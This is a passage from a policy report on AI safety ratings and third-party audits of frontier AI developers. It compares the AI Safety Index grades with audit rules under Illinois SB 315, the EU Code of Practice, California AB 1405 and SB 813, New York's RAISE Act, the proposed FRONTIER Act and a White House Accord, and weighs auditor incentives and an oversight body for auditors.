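Meta is the closest example of a company improving in response to the AI Safety Index. Its grade rose from D to D+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute that publishes the index notes that several companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so the law may have influenced Meta more than the index did.

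Over the same period, companies weakened much more important commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but now says it would consider this only if competitors did the same. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that OpenAI had added similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges entirely. The index had been grading all four companies, but any pressure it created was too weak to prevent this.

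### A better grade without lower risk

Publishing more improves what a disclosure index measures, but it may not improve what a safety index measures, because a company may only be revealing what it already did or describing something it doesn't do. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. The institute also recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the group that advises on safety.

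Suppose the developer of Heron improves its grade from C+ to B. To find out whether Heron has become safer, an outsider should look for something that would change only if the company's behaviour did:

| What raised the grade | How it could happen with no change in risk | What would show a real change |
|---|---|---|
| A new whistleblowing policy | Staff don't trust it or don't know about it | Staff use it, the company investigates, and those who spoke up keep their jobs |
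| A more detailed safety framework | Executives overrule it when it would delay a release | The company delays or restricts a model because it crossed a threshold |
| More tests in the system card | The company had already run them privately | Test records show that the work began after the previous grade |
| Better benchmark results | The company trained the model on similar questions | The model also does better on new questions that the developer hasn't seen |

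The best checks on whether a developer has improved use measures that didn't count towards its grade. If Heron's developer improves on everything the rater scores and nothing else, it has probably been trying to raise its grade. Even then, the effort can be useful, because staff and journalists can hold the company to a promise it has published.

### Do buyers, investors or legislators use the grades?

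Companies have more reason to respond if their customers, investors or regulators care about a grade. Hannover's investors cared about its credit rating, since its share price fell when Moody's cut the rating. There is much less evidence that people act on AI ratings. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests that buyers use the index as a benchmark for how well suppliers govern themselves, but this suggestion doesn't show that any buyer has chosen a supplier this way. Better evidence would be a contract that requires a minimum grade, or an investment fund that excludes companies below a set grade.

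A company with a good grade can advertise it, as IBM could with its transparency score of 95 out of 100. But that score covers IBM's disclosures about a model called Granite 3.3, not how safe the model is. Few companies have a safety grade worth advertising, since the best in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+. Companies are more willing to publish evidence of what their models can do. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed tests of ability, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues think this is because results on ability help to sell a model, whereas results on risk could be used against its developer in court.

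The best evidence that ratings have influence comes from legislation, although the raters themselves report it. Wan and colleagues say that lawmakers incorporated the 2023 transparency index into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. If so, lawmakers used the index as a guide to what companies should disclose. That could matter more than using a company's score to decide how to treat it, because a company can ignore a rater's questions much more easily than a legal duty to answer them.

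## What do laws and voluntary accords require of auditors?

Very few laws require developers to let outsiders check their work. In the United States, only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028. California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them, and New York only requires developers to describe how they use outsiders. The European Union expects outside testing of the most powerful models but allows two large exceptions.

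### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Senate Bill 315 passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. It requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

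The developer picks and pays the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer has to provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

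The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed less than this. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

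This is a compliance audit, so the auditor may not need to prompt the model. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks, then gives its testers four days. The auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the right executive approved the release. The four-day test complies if the framework didn't specify how long testing should last.

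The fines are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. It is also about the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit, so refusing to hire an auditor would neither save nor cost such a company much money, though openly breaking a safety law would be embarrassing.

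An auditor also depends on what staff will tell her. Illinois protects employees whose jobs involve addressing critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the state or other authorities. An engineer who tells only the auditor that a monitor was switched off may not be protected.

### The EU Code and its two exceptions

Developers that don't sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, has this risk.

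A developer that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or for their operations or management. This requirement doesn't obviously rule out a fee, but an evaluator that got half its income from one developer would struggle to meet it. The developer appoints the evaluators, and can do without them in two cases.

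Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer can skip external evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must have no materially different ways to cause harm, no higher scores on relevant quick benchmarks, and no known changes that could be expected to increase the risk. This exemption makes sense for minor updates, since testing each one for a month would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But if both models score near the top of an old benchmark, that benchmark can't show whether the new model is more dangerous.

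The other exception applies when a developer has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, an honest developer could fail to find one, but so could a developer that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. Either way, the developer has to justify the exception in its report to the EU's AI Office, which can question it.

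Under the Code, developers should also give outside evaluators free access after release to a model's most capable versions and those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing. This protection is close to the safe harbor that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for in 2024.

The public may see only a summary of the developer's risk report, with sensitive material removed. Fines for breaking the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

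### California's auditors and New York's missing audit

California approved two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to be registered with the state (*AB 1405*, text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026). A covered audit checks internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Benchmark scores and letter grades like those in the AI Safety Index probably don't count, so their publishers wouldn't need to register.

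Registering looks easy, since an auditor pays a fee, lists any certifications and describes its services and procedures, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The rules on the work itself are stricter, and bar auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build or taking on a client if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The rule on business relationships seems broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests, and could apply to a firm that promotes a developer's products while auditing that developer.

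The law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while the audit is under way, so they can apply for one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

Each report has to list material gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, but the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

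The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. They must also report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that could affect their independence. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law does not require developers to hire one of these organizations.

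Early drafts gave developers a strong reason to hire an auditor anyway. If a certified model hurt someone, the company would have had a defense in court. A later draft weakened that defense to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change removed an incentive for developers to get audited, along with an incentive to look for the most lenient auditor who could give them legal protection.

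New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require independent audits, and neither does California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers in both states only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. These descriptions can help someone rating the companies, but no independent party has to check them.

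### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill in July that would go further than any of these laws. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a larger AI bill they had already released in draft. The July bill isn't law, and on 10 September MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled.

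The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of scrutiny. Large developers would hire and pay an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the Illinois revenue threshold would exclude.

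Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also face an assessment by a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, not just whether it follows its own rules. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. No test can determine whether they do, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the benefits alone.

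Verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry and report their sources of funding. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

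If a federal law like this passed, developers might not need separate audits in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois has a process for accepting federal requirements, including those on independent audits, that are equivalent to or stricter than its own.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, includes some of the same measures, but no law backs it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that hired no auditor would risk criticism, and perhaps the government's displeasure, but not a fine.

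| Instrument | Whom it binds | What outsiders examine | Who picks the auditor | What becomes public | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developers that sign | The model's systemic risks | Developer | A summary, where necessary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Compliance with the law | Developer | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 for audits |
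| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Internal controls | Client | The auditor's registration details | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want designation | Risks of AI systems | Client | The state's criteria | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | No compulsory audit | No rule | The developer's own account | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
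| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | No legal rule | No legal duty | None | September 2026 |

### Which incentives the rules change

A duty to be audited removes a developer's strongest threat, which is to have no audit. In Illinois, the developer of Heron won't be able to cite trade secrets to refuse every auditor. But it can still ask three firms how they would treat a four-day test and hire the one whose answer suits it best. Compulsory audits may even help lenient auditors, because companies that never wanted an audit must buy one.

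Banning payment by results doesn't prevent this, because the auditor can still hope to win next year's contract. Illinois reports list the audit staff, which should at least help readers notice when a developer changes auditors after a bad report.

Registration can give an auditor more to lose from exposure. In the earlier invented example, with $1.5 million in fees at stake and a $20 million loss from exposure, honesty was more profitable once the chance of exposure passed 7.5%. If exposure also cost her a registration worth $10 million in other work, the loss would be $30 million and the threshold would fall to 5%. But if she thought the state would remove her in only one in ten such cases, her expected loss from exposure would rise by just $1 million, and the threshold would fall only to 7.1%.

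California can remove auditors from its register for violations and refer them to the attorney general. The state must first warn the auditor and give her a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. If it finds that an accountant has broken the rules, it instead notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

The law gives the state power to investigate reports of misconduct but doesn't require routine inspections. The people most likely to notice a poor audit are the auditor's own staff and the client. The law protects staff from retaliation if they report it, but the client may be pleased with the audit and have no wish to report it. An auditor who is removed also loses little business as long as few laws require the audits she can no longer sell.

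### An auditor of auditors

Accounting had a similar problem after Enron. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers firms that audit listed companies and sets standards for their work. Its inspectors select past audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, oversees the board.

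An "auditor of auditors" for AI would do the same for evaluators. Its inspectors could ask for the file on Heron and find that the auditor had accepted the developer's summary of a test without asking for the logs. Someone who read only the redacted public report could not discover this. The best argument for such a body is that it makes bad audits more likely to be exposed when secrecy protects them.

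California considered something similar in a version of SB 813 analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI audits, and procedures for suspending auditors. The final law has no commission. Instead, a state agency writes criteria for choosing verifiers, with advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will help, but their employers have an interest in standards they already meet.

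Critics object that the science is too young for fixed standards. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Others worry that early standards would lock in today's methods. A rule that named SWE-bench Pro while OpenAI still recommended it could have kept auditors using that test long after its faults were known.

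This is a strong objection to writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one to rules of conduct. An auditor can keep her records, disclose who pays her and list what she couldn't see, whichever benchmark is best that year. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid fixing methods in law by having each verifier propose its own and letting the government revoke a license when new technology makes those methods obsolete. California also has to review its criteria regularly.

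Under rules of conduct, an inspector could confirm that Heron's auditor documented a two-day search for dangerous abilities, but would need a standard for good testing to judge the search too short. Until the field agrees on one, inspectors will have to rely on their own expertise, and most people who have that expertise work for evaluators or developers. Latham & Watkins expects a similar shortage of auditors in Illinois, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.
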